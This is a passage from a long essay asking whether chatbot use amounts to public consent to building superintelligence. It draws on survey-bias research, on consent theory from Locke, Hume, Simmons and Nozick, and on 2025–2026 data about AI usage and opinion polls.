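A bias of this size would change the result of some votes but not others. If everyone in the Alaska survey overstated what they would pay by 35%, real support for the plan at $30 would equal stated support at about $40, which was still just over half. Real support at $60 would equal stated support at $81, or about 45% if support falls in a straight line between $60 and $120. The bias would therefore have made a narrow defeat at $60 look like a narrow win. Dividing the $2.8 billion estimate by 1.35 still leaves about $2.1 billion, roughly 500 times the $4 million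 figure.

Carson thinks that much of the bias comes from bad incentives in the questions. He and Theodore Groves worked out what a self-interested respondent would do with different kinds of question:

| Question | Why an untrue answer might help | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Would you donate to this cause? | A "yes" encourages the fundraisers, and other people may pay | Too high |
| Would you buy this new product? | A "yes" makes a launch likelier, and the respondent can decide later | Too high |
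| Would you buy this existing product? | A "no" may persuade the seller to cut the price | Too low |
| Would you vote for this policy at this cost to you? | It wouldn't | None, under the right conditions |

Economists call a survey consequential if the government could make everyone pay should the policy go ahead, the answer has no effect on later offers, and respondents see some chance of the government taking the results into account. On this view, answering the survey is a kind of behaviour, like voting in an advisory referendum. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, describe this as a new paradigm for thinking about hypothetical bias. But it assumes that respondents think about their interests and trust that somebody will read the results. If Hausman is right that people make up their answers on the spot, good incentives will not help much.

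Carson and three colleagues also compared survey estimates with estimates based on behaviour. How far people travel to a fishing site reveals something about what it is worth to them, and what they pay for a house reveals something about the value they place on clean air. Across 83 studies and 616 comparisons, the survey estimates averaged 0.89 times the estimates from behaviour. This is good evidence against the idea that surveys always exaggerate. It is weaker evidence about passive use, because all these comparisons concern things that people use or pay for indirectly. Carson also warns that published studies tend to report either close agreement or a huge gap, which makes it easy to pick results that support either side.

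### Surveys against real votes

For policy questions, the best check on a survey is an actual vote. Arrow and colleagues recommended in 1993 that researchers find a real referendum on a public good with a known cost, put the same choice to a survey sample with the usual information, and compare the results. If the survey predicted the vote, that would count in favour of contingent valuation in general.

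Carson reports that researchers have compared surveys with votes on a small number of American ballot measures, using nearly identical wording in both. The surveys came close to the votes, and they underestimated support when the researchers counted "don't know" as a "no". He says that Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao also interpret these comparisons favourably in *From Exxon to BP* (2012), the overview that opened that year's debate. Like many environmental goods, the measures generally offered both something that voters might use and something that they merely cared about, so these tests are more direct evidence about passive use than comparisons with fishing trips and house prices are.

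Comparisons of surveys with votes are probably the most important evidence for anyone who trusts behaviour more than talk, because voting is behaviour. When a survey uses the ballot question, the answers largely agree with the votes. The economist Howard Bowen suggested in 1943 that polling a well-chosen sample might even be more accurate than a vote, unless everyone turned out.

But the evidence comes from few cases, all in states or localities, since the United States holds no national referendums. Carson also notes that polls predict votes well when they take place shortly before the vote and people are unlikely to learn much more. A poll on superintelligence meets neither condition, because no vote is coming and no campaign has told people the arguments on each side.

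### Polls on AI by the same standard

The evidence favours survey questions that describe a specific policy, state what it would cost the respondent, ask for a vote, and make clear that a government might act on the result. Pew's question about the pace of AI does none of these things. It asks only for an attitude, and a respondent who says that AI is advancing too quickly may want a ban, a new regulator, or just fewer pop-ups for AI writing tools.

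A question about prohibiting superintelligence comes closer because it specifies a policy. But unless it also describes what people would give up, respondents will answer based on whatever sacrifice they imagine, which may be none. A prohibition could mean waiting longer for new medicines or having a lower income than otherwise. Someone who supports it believing that only OpenAI's investors would lose money might not support it if they had to pay $500 a year for it. Others might oppose a ban because they wrongly think it would take away their chatbots. And if the NOAA panel's example carries over, a pollster who asks about "forbidding" superintelligence will find less support than one who asks about "not allowing" it.

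The panel also wanted survey designers to keep a general dislike of big business from affecting answers about a particular programme. This concern is unusually relevant to AI. Most Americans lack confidence in the companies developing it, so some of the support for a ban probably reflects their opinion of those companies.

Polls on AI are still informative, mainly about the direction of opinion and about comparisons. Arrow and colleagues noted that market researchers find surveys better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand. By analogy, Pew's finding that people are more positive about chatbots' effect on their productivity than about AI's future effect on society is more reliable than either percentage alone. Different wording could probably shift Pew's figures on the pace of AI by a fair amount, but it seems very unlikely to reverse a margin of 63% to 2%. A legislator can't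 learn from such a poll how much people would give up for a slower pace.

Interviewers in a better survey could describe a particular treaty, quote each household a randomly chosen cost, and read out the arguments on both sides before asking for a vote. To test for embedding, they could tell half of the respondents that the treaty would prevent a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other half that it would prevent a 10% chance. If support were the same in both groups, the answers might reflect a general feeling about AI. They might also reflect confusion, since Carson accepts that people often understand small probabilities poorly, both in surveys and when buying insurance.

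In a survey about superintelligence, describing the scenario accurately would be harder than writing the question. Interviewers in the Alaska survey could say how many birds had died and when the populations would probably recover, but pollsters have no agreed account of what superintelligence would do. The panel warned that respondents who don't believe the scenario are in effect answering a different question.

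## When using something counts as consent

Even if usage figures and surveys both showed that most people liked what the AI companies were planning, that would not show that those people had consented. A patient can want an operation she has not yet agreed to, or agree to one she dreads. The strong form of the industry's claim is that people agree by using AI, and philosophers have argued for more than 300 years about whether using something can count as agreeing.

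The best-known argument that using something counts as consent is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that nobody comes under a government's power without his own consent, so he had to explain how this could be true of people who had never expressed any. His answer was tacit consent, meaning agreement inferred from conduct. He wrote that anyone who enjoys any part of a country consents to obey its laws, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway". The claim that people have accepted AI by using chatbots is close to this argument.

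David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), thought it absurd to infer that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He argued that staying can show consent only if people believe they have a choice, and most believe they owe allegiance to the government they were born under. Nor can a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day simply leave. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man on a ship freely consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, although he was carried on asleep and would drown if he jumped.

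Hume argued that staying aboard a ship doesn't show consent to the captain's rule if leaving means drowning. His objection hardly affects the claim that users consent to a chatbot's rules, because they can close the app without coming to harm. It does affect the claim that they consent to superintelligence, because closing the app would not let them escape its effects.

Hume also pointed to the Revolution of 1688, in which "the majority of seven hundred" changed the royal succession for nearly ten million people. He did not doubt that most of them accepted the change willingly, but they were given no choice. Even if chatbot users are just as content with the labs' plans, they are only going along with a decision other people made.

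Even Locke's doctrine commits users to less than it seems to. The obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a traveller is free of it once he leaves the country. Only an express promise makes anyone a permanent member of a society, and a father cannot bind his children by any agreement. On Locke's terms, a ChatGPT user accepts OpenAI's rules only while he uses ChatGPT, and accepts nothing that continues after he stops or that affects his children.

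### Simmons's conditions for tacit consent

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1979) argued that Locke applied the idea of tacit consent too broadly, but that genuine tacit consent is fairly common outside politics. He imagined a chairman who ends a board meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday and that attendance is compulsory, then asks for objections. By staying silent, the members consent to the change and take on a duty to attend on Tuesday.

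Silence has this effect only if it meets five conditions:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. It is clear when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person.

If the chairman required objectors to cut off an arm, silence would not count as consent. Nor would it count if objecting required a perfect back handspring, or meant losing their jobs and company benefits. But silence would still count if members were only nervous of the chairman, or afraid that he wouldn't give them a lift to the station.

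Simmons wrote these conditions for when silence counts as consent, and opening a chatbot is an act. But he allowed that nearly any act can express consent in the right circumstances, and his conditions are a reasonable test of whether the circumstances are right.

When people sign up for ChatGPT, they know OpenAI is asking them to agree to something, such as terms of service or a monthly charge, but it doesn't ask whether they agree to the development of superintelligence.

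People also have no recognised way or time to refuse advanced AI. Nobody in the industry counts staying away from chatbots as refusal. Nobody has announced a date after which it will be too late to object either, so a person who is waiting to see how AI turns out can't know how long to wait.

The industry's claim is stronger on whether people can easily refuse, since a user can cancel in minutes and almost everybody managed without a chatbot until a few years ago. But the journalist Sigal Samuel rejected the claim in a 2024 essay for Vox, which named "Our use is our consent" as a common objection to giving the public a say over AI. Samuel argued that people often use technology under a kind of coercion because they fear falling behind at work if they don't, and gave her own presence on X as an example. By Simmons's standard this is probably not coercion, because a journalist who left X would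 lose some advantage but not her livelihood. An employee whose boss requires AI is closer to the board member who must resign to object. For most people who use chatbots in their own time, though, the problem with calling it consent is that nobody asked them, and that would be true however easily they could refuse.

### Approving and agreeing

Simmons traced many mistakes about consent to a confusion between an attitude and an act. In one sense, to consent to something is just to approve of it. In the sense that gives other people rights, consent is something a person does, and it commits them however they feel about it. Simmons thought that even voting is normally a sign of approval and not an act of consent to the political system, because the average voter does not intend to consent to anything. So even if revealed preference worked perfectly, and using AI products proved that people approved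 of the labs' plans, it would not prove that they had consented in the sense that gives the labs rights.

He also distinguished acts that express consent from acts that only "imply" it. Some acts would be pointless unless the person were ready to consent, such as lecturing at length that only an idiot would refuse. Using a chatbot is different, because the chatbot writes an equally good report for somebody who hates the idea of superintelligence.

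Other acts imply consent by showing that the person would have agreed if asked. This is probably the most natural way to understand the industry's claim. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions*, it seems to justify an action only when the person cannot actually consent, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient. Members of the public can answer for themselves, so anyone who thinks they would agree can ask them.

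Simmons quotes Jeremy Bentham's joke about this kind of reasoning. An English judge had said that the whole kingdom gave its "virtual consent" to the laws. Bentham imagined a ruler of Morocco congratulating his people on the same good fortune, since their virtual representative, the ruler himself, made all their laws.

### How far an agreement reaches

Real consent also has limits. Archard (2009), in *A Nod's as Good as a Wink*, gives the example of a woman called Smith. When she orders a meal or gives a taxi driver an address, she agrees to pay, because everybody knows that meals and taxis have to be paid for. But she does not consent to sex with Jones by agreeing to go back to his apartment for a few drinks, even if he hoped that she had.

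According to an essay from the Prindle Institute, consent has a "subject, scope and duration", and someone who lends a driver a car for an errand has not authorised every journey. ChatGPT subscribers plainly consent to paying the bill. They also consent to some change, because they expect OpenAI to replace the model with better ones and could hardly object when it does. There is no sharp point at which new models fall outside that consent. But a subscriber who dislikes a new model can leave and have nothing more to do with it, while superintelligence would affect people who had cancelled years earlier. A person can consent to a service on Monday and withdraw on Tuesday, as the Prindle essay points out, but nobody could withdraw from superintelligence.

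Consent usually has to be informed as well. Estlund notes in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* that people who base authority on consent generally consider it null unless it is informed and uncoerced. Samuel doubted that much of the public was informed, and asked how many people knew that AI's energy demand was leading Google and Microsoft to go back on their climate pledges. Dash (2025) goes further in *The Internet of Consent*, saying that consent no longer exists on the internet because nobody reads the terms of service. If he is right, a clause about superintelligence in those terms would not help the labs much in claiming that users had consented to it.

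Samuel's example shows that users don't know everything, which is true of every purchase. The lack of information is more serious with superintelligence because the labs don't know the risks either. A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation goes wrong, but no lab can reliably estimate how likely superintelligence is to go wrong. People can still consent to unknown risks, as volunteers do in the first human trial of a drug. But the researchers tell them that the risks are unknown, let them drop out, and give the drug to nobody who hasn't volunteered.

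### People who never agreed

Most people don't use ChatGPT, but they would share the risks of superintelligence with those who do. Simmons defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act, according to the summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*. I can therefore let you drive my car but not my neighbour's, and ChatGPT users can at most accept a risk to themselves.

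Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* compares the labs to a man who experiments with explosive chemicals in his apartment until a neighbour calls the police. It would make no difference if half the building bought cleaning products from him. *The perpetual technological cage* gives a similar reason for signing the statement against superintelligence: everybody will share the risks but not the benefits.

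This argument can be taken too far, however. Aircraft fly over the houses of people who never fly, and there would be no airports if each of them had a veto. Locke wrote that the consent of every individual is "next to impossible ever to be had", and argued that people who join a political community agree to accept the decisions of its majority. Under this rule, a society can impose risks on a minority that objects and on people who have never thought about the matter.

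But chatbot users are not a majority in Locke's sense. They have made no joint decision, and even in the United States they were not a majority of adults when Pew asked. Non-users can reasonably demand that a body accountable to them make the decision. Similarly, the statement against superintelligence would keep the prohibition in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus on safety.

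Émile Torres complained in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. This is a weaker complaint, because hardly any company asks before it launches a product. Samuel conceded that inventors introduced the printing press, the telegraph and electricity without consulting the public. But she argued that none of these inventions threatened to wipe out humanity, and that governments have sought common rules for the few technologies that might, as in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

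Elections are not the only way to ask the public. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. Its members could state their views directly, so nobody would need to infer them from app usage.

### Whether accepting benefits creates a duty

People sometimes owe things they never agreed to. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their own liberty, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed this into the principle of fair play in 1964. *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons 1979) sets out Rawls's principle and defends a modified form of it. Rawls's version applies to a just and mutually beneficial scheme that works only if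 nearly everyone makes some sacrifice, but that lets an individual enjoy the benefits without making one. Under the principle, anyone who accepts the benefits has a duty to do their part.

A defender of the labs could adapt this by saying that chatbot users have benefited from AI development, so they can't fairly refuse to accept where it leads. Users would then have a duty to accept it whether or not they had consented.

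Robert Nozick rejected the whole principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours find a public address system and use it for entertainment. They assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 adults, including you, one day a year to play records and tell stories. You occasionally open your window and enjoy it over the first 138 days, and then your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no duty to take it, since you might prefer no entertainment at all to giving up a day. He argued that, at the very least, a person should have a duty to do their share only if the benefits to them exceed the burden. Even if the principle were amended only in this way, people who think superintelligence would harm them more than chatbots have helped them would have no duty to accept it.

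Simmons replied that Nozick's listener has only received benefits, while the principle applies to people who accept them. He imagined a man called Jones who angrily refuses to help his neighbours pay for a well, then takes water from it every night. Jones has never consented to the scheme, but he has accepted its benefits and owes his share. In Simmons's view, accepting a benefit means either trying to get it and succeeding, or taking it willingly and knowingly.

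Chatbot users are much more like Jones than like Nozick's listener, because they have to open the chatbot themselves. AI summaries in search results are more like the loudspeakers. So Nozick's example does not excuse chatbot users. But Jones's case also helps critics of the industry, because it shows that taking the water does not cancel a refusal. Likewise, someone who signs the statement against superintelligence and then asks ChatGPT for a recipe has not cancelled their refusal.

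There are also reasons to doubt that accepting a chatbot creates a duty to accept superintelligence. Hart's duty is to people who have restricted their own liberty for the common benefit, whereas OpenAI is a company selling a service. Subscribers do their part by paying the bill, and free users are using the service at the price OpenAI chose. If users owe anything more, they may owe it to the people whose writing was used to train the models. Dash, for example, complains that companies trained AI on his website without his consent.

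The duty is only to contribute to the scheme that produced the benefit, and Simmons thought each person's share should be proportional to what they get out of it. Jones owes money or work for the well, but he does not owe his neighbours support for a plan to dam the river, even if they hope to pay for the dam by selling water.

The principle of fair play better supports the other side. If governments or labs agreed to hold back from superintelligence, each would restrict its own liberty for the benefit of all, as Hart described. A lab that accepted this protection but secretly kept developing superintelligence would take advantage of the others' restraint.

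### Users who know what the labs plan

The labs are open about wanting to build superintelligence. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* discusses how to manage its development, and RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) reports that both OpenAI and Meta want to build it. Some subscribers know this and keep paying. Hume thought the truest tacit consent to a government comes from a foreigner who knows its ruler and laws before settling in the country, and an informed subscriber looks a lot like that foreigner.

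The philosopher Stephen Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, gives the argument more support. He defends the unfashionable view that people consent to a government by living under it, and argues that they need not intend to consent. A sign at a port terminal in Barbados said that anyone who entered consented to a search. Puryear went in only because he wanted to see Bridgetown, but he thinks he consented to a search because he had read the sign. He also argues that ignorance doesn't always excuse people. A man who orders a meal without realising that restaurants charge for food still has to pay if he should have known.

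On this account, a subscriber can't deny consent on the grounds that she only wanted help with her spreadsheets. But Puryear requires that people know, or should know, both what they are consenting to and that their act counts as consent. The informed subscriber knows about the labs' plans, but no one has announced that subscribing counts as agreeing to them. T. R. Edward challenges Simmons's awareness requirement with the case of a board member who stops listening. But a ChatGPT user has no duty to follow OpenAI's announcements comparable to a board member's duty to listen at a meeting.

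Without such a sign, the informed subscriber's payments fund the labs' plans but do not authorise them. On Joseph Raz's definition, as given in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, people consent only if they believe that their action will change someone else's rights or duties, and that it will do so because they believe it. Few people believe this when they renew a subscription.

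If a lab's payment page said that every subscriber accepts the development of superintelligence and the risk to themselves, then on Puryear's view subscribers would consent by paying, subject to the usual doubts about small print. The notice would not cover anyone else, just as the sign in Barbados did not allow the authorities to search people who stayed on the beach.

Even without a sign of consent, an informed subscriber can't complain that the labs deceived her about their aims. But the plans she knows about include safeguards. OpenAI wrote that major governments could set up a joint project, or that developers could agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow each year. It added that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, for superintelligence. If her payments count as agreement to what OpenAI announced, they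 count only as agreement to superintelligence with that kind of oversight. Similarly, someone who lends a car to a driver who has promised to fix the brakes has not agreed to let him drive it without the repair.

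## What the usage figures show

Using a chatbot could be good evidence of what people want, even if it authorises nothing. OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That is roughly one person in seven worldwide using it each week. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*).

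A weekly user is anyone who used the service at least once in seven days, and a monthly user is anyone who did so in a month. Somebody who asked ChatGPT one question in a week counts the same as somebody who worked with it all week. Monthly counts are higher because they include people who use the service only every few weeks. ChatGPT's monthly figure should be about 1.3 times its weekly one, according to an analysis of August 2025 traffic in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Comparing one company's monthly users with another's weekly users therefore overstates the first company's relative popularity.

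Faisal warns that the number of subscribers has not really doubled since February, because the 50 million OpenAI reported then left out business customers. OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users at the time, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The comparable growth is therefore from about 59 million to 100 million, or about 70% in nine months, which is still very fast.

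User counts for ChatGPT's rivals are harder to interpret. Gemini had hundreds of millions of monthly users by late 2025 and was growing faster than ChatGPT, according to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) by the research institute Epoch AI. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI, which it has built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Epoch AI could not tell how many of them had chosen to use it and how many had triggered it once by accident.

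### How often people use AI, and for what

The most detailed figures for the United States come from a March 2026 poll by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults from a panel it recruits by sampling home addresses, and half had used an AI service in the past week. ChatGPT was the most used, at 31% of adults, followed by Gemini (21%), Microsoft's Copilot (11%), Meta AI (8%), Grok (5%) and Claude (3%).

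Most of this use was light. Of the users, 34% had used AI on one day that week, 49% on two to five days and 16% on six or seven. Asked about the day they used it most, 62% said they had done one or two quick tasks, and 6% said they had relied on it heavily. So about 3% of American adults relied heavily on AI on at least one day that week.

Use has grown quickly since then. The share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, which reports data from the same polling partnership. SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) reports that weekly chatbot use rose from 52% of adults in February to 65% in May. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) reports that a poll for Elon University also found 65% in May. Epoch AI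 began a monthly tracker in October, but its *Polling on AI usage* (2026) cautions that some of the tracker's wording has changed. For example, the new scale stops at "5 or more days", so it can't extend the series on six-day use.

The surveys disagree about daily use by more than growth could explain. Verasight's *AI Adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 26% of adults said in December 2025 that they used AI tools at least once a day. Only 8% told Ipsos in March that they had used AI on six or seven days of the past week. One plausible reason is that people who think of themselves as daily users skip more days than they realise, which shows up when they are asked about a particular week.

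Browsing records also suggest that people are poor judges of how much they use AI. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, and Michigan State University collected browser histories covering about 14 million website visits and compared them with the same people's survey answers. Recorded and reported use were only weakly correlated, according to Mr Branding's *People Talk About AI All the Time. Almost Nobody Uses It Much* (2025). For most people, AI sites made up less than 1% of visits, and many people never went to one. The share was about 1% for students and about half that for the general public. ChatGPT received about 85% of the visits to AI sites. People typically arrived from a search engine or a login page and went on to an educational site or a professional tool, so they seem to have used AI briefly during other tasks.

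Of these studies, only this one observed individuals instead of asking them, but it has two large gaps. It left out mobile apps, and its results came out in October 2025, before the recent growth. People downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times between October 2024 and September 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that use was moving from the website to the app. A share of page views is also a poor measure of value. Most people visit their bank's website far less often than news sites, but would hate to lose it.

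The polls and OpenAI's own data broadly agree on what people use AI for. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, as summarised by Epoch AI, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for the largest shares of messages. In the March 2026 poll, 80% of users had ever used AI to look something up, 59% to write or edit text, 55% for advice or learning, 53% to brainstorm, 37% for technical work such as programming and 10% for friendship or companionship. Epoch AI concludes that for most people these tools work as a better search engine and a writing aid.

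### Use that is hard to avoid

Some people who count as users never went looking for AI. Ipsos asked users of three services how they had reached them in the past week, and respondents could give more than one answer:

| Service | Adults who used it | Opened its own site or app | Saw an AI answer while searching | Used it inside another product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 21% | 39% | 47% | 32% |
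| Microsoft Copilot | 11% | 42% | 23% | 61% |
| Meta AI | 8% | 21% | 40% | 55% |

The last three columns are shares of each service's users. As a share of all adults, about 8% had opened Gemini itself, 5% Copilot and 2% Meta AI. These are minimum figures for deliberate use, because someone who clicks the Gemini button in Gmail has also chosen to use it. But for these three services, the headline number is at least twice the number of people who sought the product out.

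Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found across several countries that younger people are usually much more likely than older people to use ChatGPT, but that the age gap is smaller for Gemini and minimal for Copilot and Meta AI. The Reuters Institute thinks this is probably because companies have embedded these tools in products that everybody already uses. People's interest in a tool affects who uses it when they have to seek it out, but mostly doesn't when it comes with WhatsApp or Word.

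Surveys are inconsistent in how they count AI that people didn't ask for. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries in search results, but only 50% told Ipsos they had used any AI service, so many people must read AI answers without thinking of themselves as users. Others count themselves as users because of those answers. Only 75% of AI users told Ipsos they had ever typed a question or prompt, which would be about 38% of adults.

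Even the lower figure represents tens of millions of people who went to a chatbot and asked it something, and two-thirds of users returned on a second day within the week. People do not keep returning to a product they find useless, especially one so easy to close. Excluding people who encountered AI without asking for it makes the user base smaller, but the remaining users' behavior is still evidence that they find it useful.

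### Employers, and people who abstain

Pressure from employers could be another reason to discount use as evidence of consent. In a Gallup poll from February 2026, about three in ten employees used AI at work daily or a few times a week, about two in ten used it less often, and about half used it once a year or never (Associated Press report in Daily Sabah, *Many US workers avoid AI amid ethical, job security concerns*, 2026). A later study by Gallup and two partners found that 28% of employees used AI weekly (Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026).

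Much of this use is the workers' own idea. Among people who used AI for their jobs, half told Ipsos they had used only their own subscription or a free version, and 33% had used only a service their employer provided. Rainie and Anderson found that 49% of adults without a job use a chatbot weekly, which employers can't account for.

Employers do seem to affect how people use AI, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), 38% of employed users on free versions use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who pay for themselves and 76% of those whose employer pays. Epoch AI can't tell whether the subscriptions cause the work use or people who rely on AI at work ask their employers for subscriptions. Some workers with no company account may also be using their own because they fear that faster colleagues will outdo them, which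 none of these surveys would record as pressure.

When Gallup asked employees why they don't use the AI tools their companies provide, 46% said they preferred to keep working as they do now. About four in ten were ethically opposed to AI, worried about data privacy or doubted that AI could help with their work. About a quarter had tried it at work and not found it helpful. Because these employees have access to AI, and often encouragement to use it, their choice not to is fairly strong evidence of what they want.

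Ethical objection is less common in the population as a whole. Verasight found that 22% of adults never use AI tools. When asked why, 48% of them said they had not found a use for the tools, 37% did not trust them, 29% worried about AI's wider effect on society, 26% about privacy and 17% about the environment. Only 3% said that AI was too expensive. Not using AI tools is therefore a poor sign of opposition to AI, since the most common reason is having no use for them.

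Based on these answers, an estimated 6% of adults (29% of 22%) avoid AI for the sake of society. Suppose again that 30% of the public seriously fear an AI catastrophe, and that all of these abstainers are among them. Then a fifth of the fearful refuse to use AI. If everybody else used it, 24 of every 94 users, or about 26%, would fear a catastrophe, compared with 30% of the public.

### What AI is worth to its users

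Spending is a better guide than use to how much people value AI. In March, 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves, 3% for Gemini, 5% for Copilot and about 1% each for Claude and Grok. Copilot's figure probably includes many people who wanted Word and Excel and got the AI with them. Without Copilot, at most about a tenth of adults were buying an AI subscription, and fewer if some people had more than one. Andreessen's $200-a-month enthusiasts are rare. About 7% of adults had a paid ChatGPT plan, including those whose employer or school paid, and a quarter of them said it was ChatGPT Pro, which then cost $200 a month. That is less than 2% of adults, though 30% of people with a paid plan were not sure which one they had.

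Free versions make these figures hard to interpret. About four in ten users said that a service prompted them at least once or twice a month to upgrade, and many evidently declined. Turning down extra use doesn't show how much they would mind losing the free use they already had.

Economists can estimate how much people value a product by asking how much money they would need to give it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI and published the result in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025. The average user wanted $98 to go without it for a month. Multiplying by 12 months and about 82 million American users, they estimated that generative AI was worth about $97 billion a year to those users. This is consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Since most users pay nothing, hardly any of it appears in sales figures.

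The exact figure may be too high. The NOAA panel warned that people exaggerate the compensation they would accept, and a few people naming very large sums can pull up an average. Someone who would need $98 to go without AI for one month might need much less for the twelfth, having found other ways to get things done. But the estimate would have to be 50 times too high for the typical user's gain to be trivial. It also fits with how people otherwise behave, so the industry is right that people value the products.

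However, users were asked about giving up AI for a month while their colleagues, classmates and competitors kept using it. A student whose essays compete for grades with essays that ChatGPT helped to write might want $98 to give it up alone, because she would fall behind, but nothing if the whole class gave it up too. Some of the $98 could therefore be compensation for the disadvantage of being the only one without it.

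If the product's gains and costs were in dollars, each resident of the town of 1,000 people would ask for just under $100 to be the only one to stop using it. A researcher adding up the answers would report a surplus of nearly $100,000, although everyone would be $200 better off if the product disappeared. The estimate would be the same for a town where the product did no harm, because consumer-surplus estimates hold everybody else's behaviour fixed. They also leave out any benefit that one person's use brings to others.

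### From valuing the product to wanting faster progress

Usage figures are weak evidence of whether people approve of AI companies. The strongest evidence would be customers switching companies out of disapproval, but totals don't show this, because someone who left OpenAI in disgust and moved to Gemini would still count as one AI user. Figures for each product would reflect the move but not the reason for it. Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30% between August and November 2025, against 5% for ChatGPT, but the cause could have been a better model or Google's power to put it in front of people.

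The case that use shows support for the pace of development is stronger. People use AI more as it improves, and OpenAI's revenue was growing more than fourfold a year in August 2025. Today's users benefit from several years of rapid progress, and many of them would not be using a chatbot at all if the labs had stopped at the first version of ChatGPT.

Most people use AI for things that don't obviously need the fastest possible progress. Epoch AI points out that the tests labs try to do well on, such as advanced mathematics, programming and long independent tasks, seem far removed from looking up a fact or a product recommendation. It adds that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so ordinary users may benefit anyway. But in late 2025 only a small fraction of users regularly used the "reasoning" modes that showed what the best models could do. When Ipsos asked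 users how often a service had switched them to a weaker or slower model, a quarter weren't sure. People who can't tell which model they are using are probably not expressing a strong view about how soon the next one should be released.

The usage figures most relevant to superintelligence are those for agents, AI systems that complete tasks on their own. As of March, 9% of AI users had ever tried one, which is fewer than one adult in twenty. That share has probably risen, because OpenAI has just given its paying customers worldwide an always-on agent called Dots. If Dots catches on, that will be evidence that people like having an agent that follows their instructions and that they can switch off.

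## Polls on slowing, regulating or banning advanced AI

People can't register an objection to future AI systems by using or avoiding today's, so most of the evidence of opposition comes from polls. Opposition covers several positions. A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law about it, want strict rules without wanting a ban, or want a ban on superintelligence while being happy with ChatGPT. Support is above 80% for some of these positions and nearer 20% for others.

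### The pace of AI

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

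In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and researchers at other companies backed him in public, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. The news seems to have had little effect on the AP-NORC figure, since Pew had already found 63% in February. The polls differ more in the other answers. Pew had 16% who were unsure, while AP-NORC had hardly anyone undecided, and almost all of the extra answers were "about right" or "too slow". Most people who are unsure about the pace may therefore not mind it, though the polls were seven months apart.

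In other polls, the share of people who say AI is moving too fast ranges from about half to 71%. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the highest figure, from a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in May. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides from a firm that also tests which videos win support for Democrats, reports 57% saying too fast and 2% too slow. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports the lowest figure, half of 1,502 registered voters polled in September. That poll was for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched after losing a race for Congress in which he was a top target of the AI industry. His group had good reason to hope for a higher figure, so the sponsor's interests don't explain the spread.

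Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of AI development. Of those polled, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll earlier that month, similarly concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. It adds that they are hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs.

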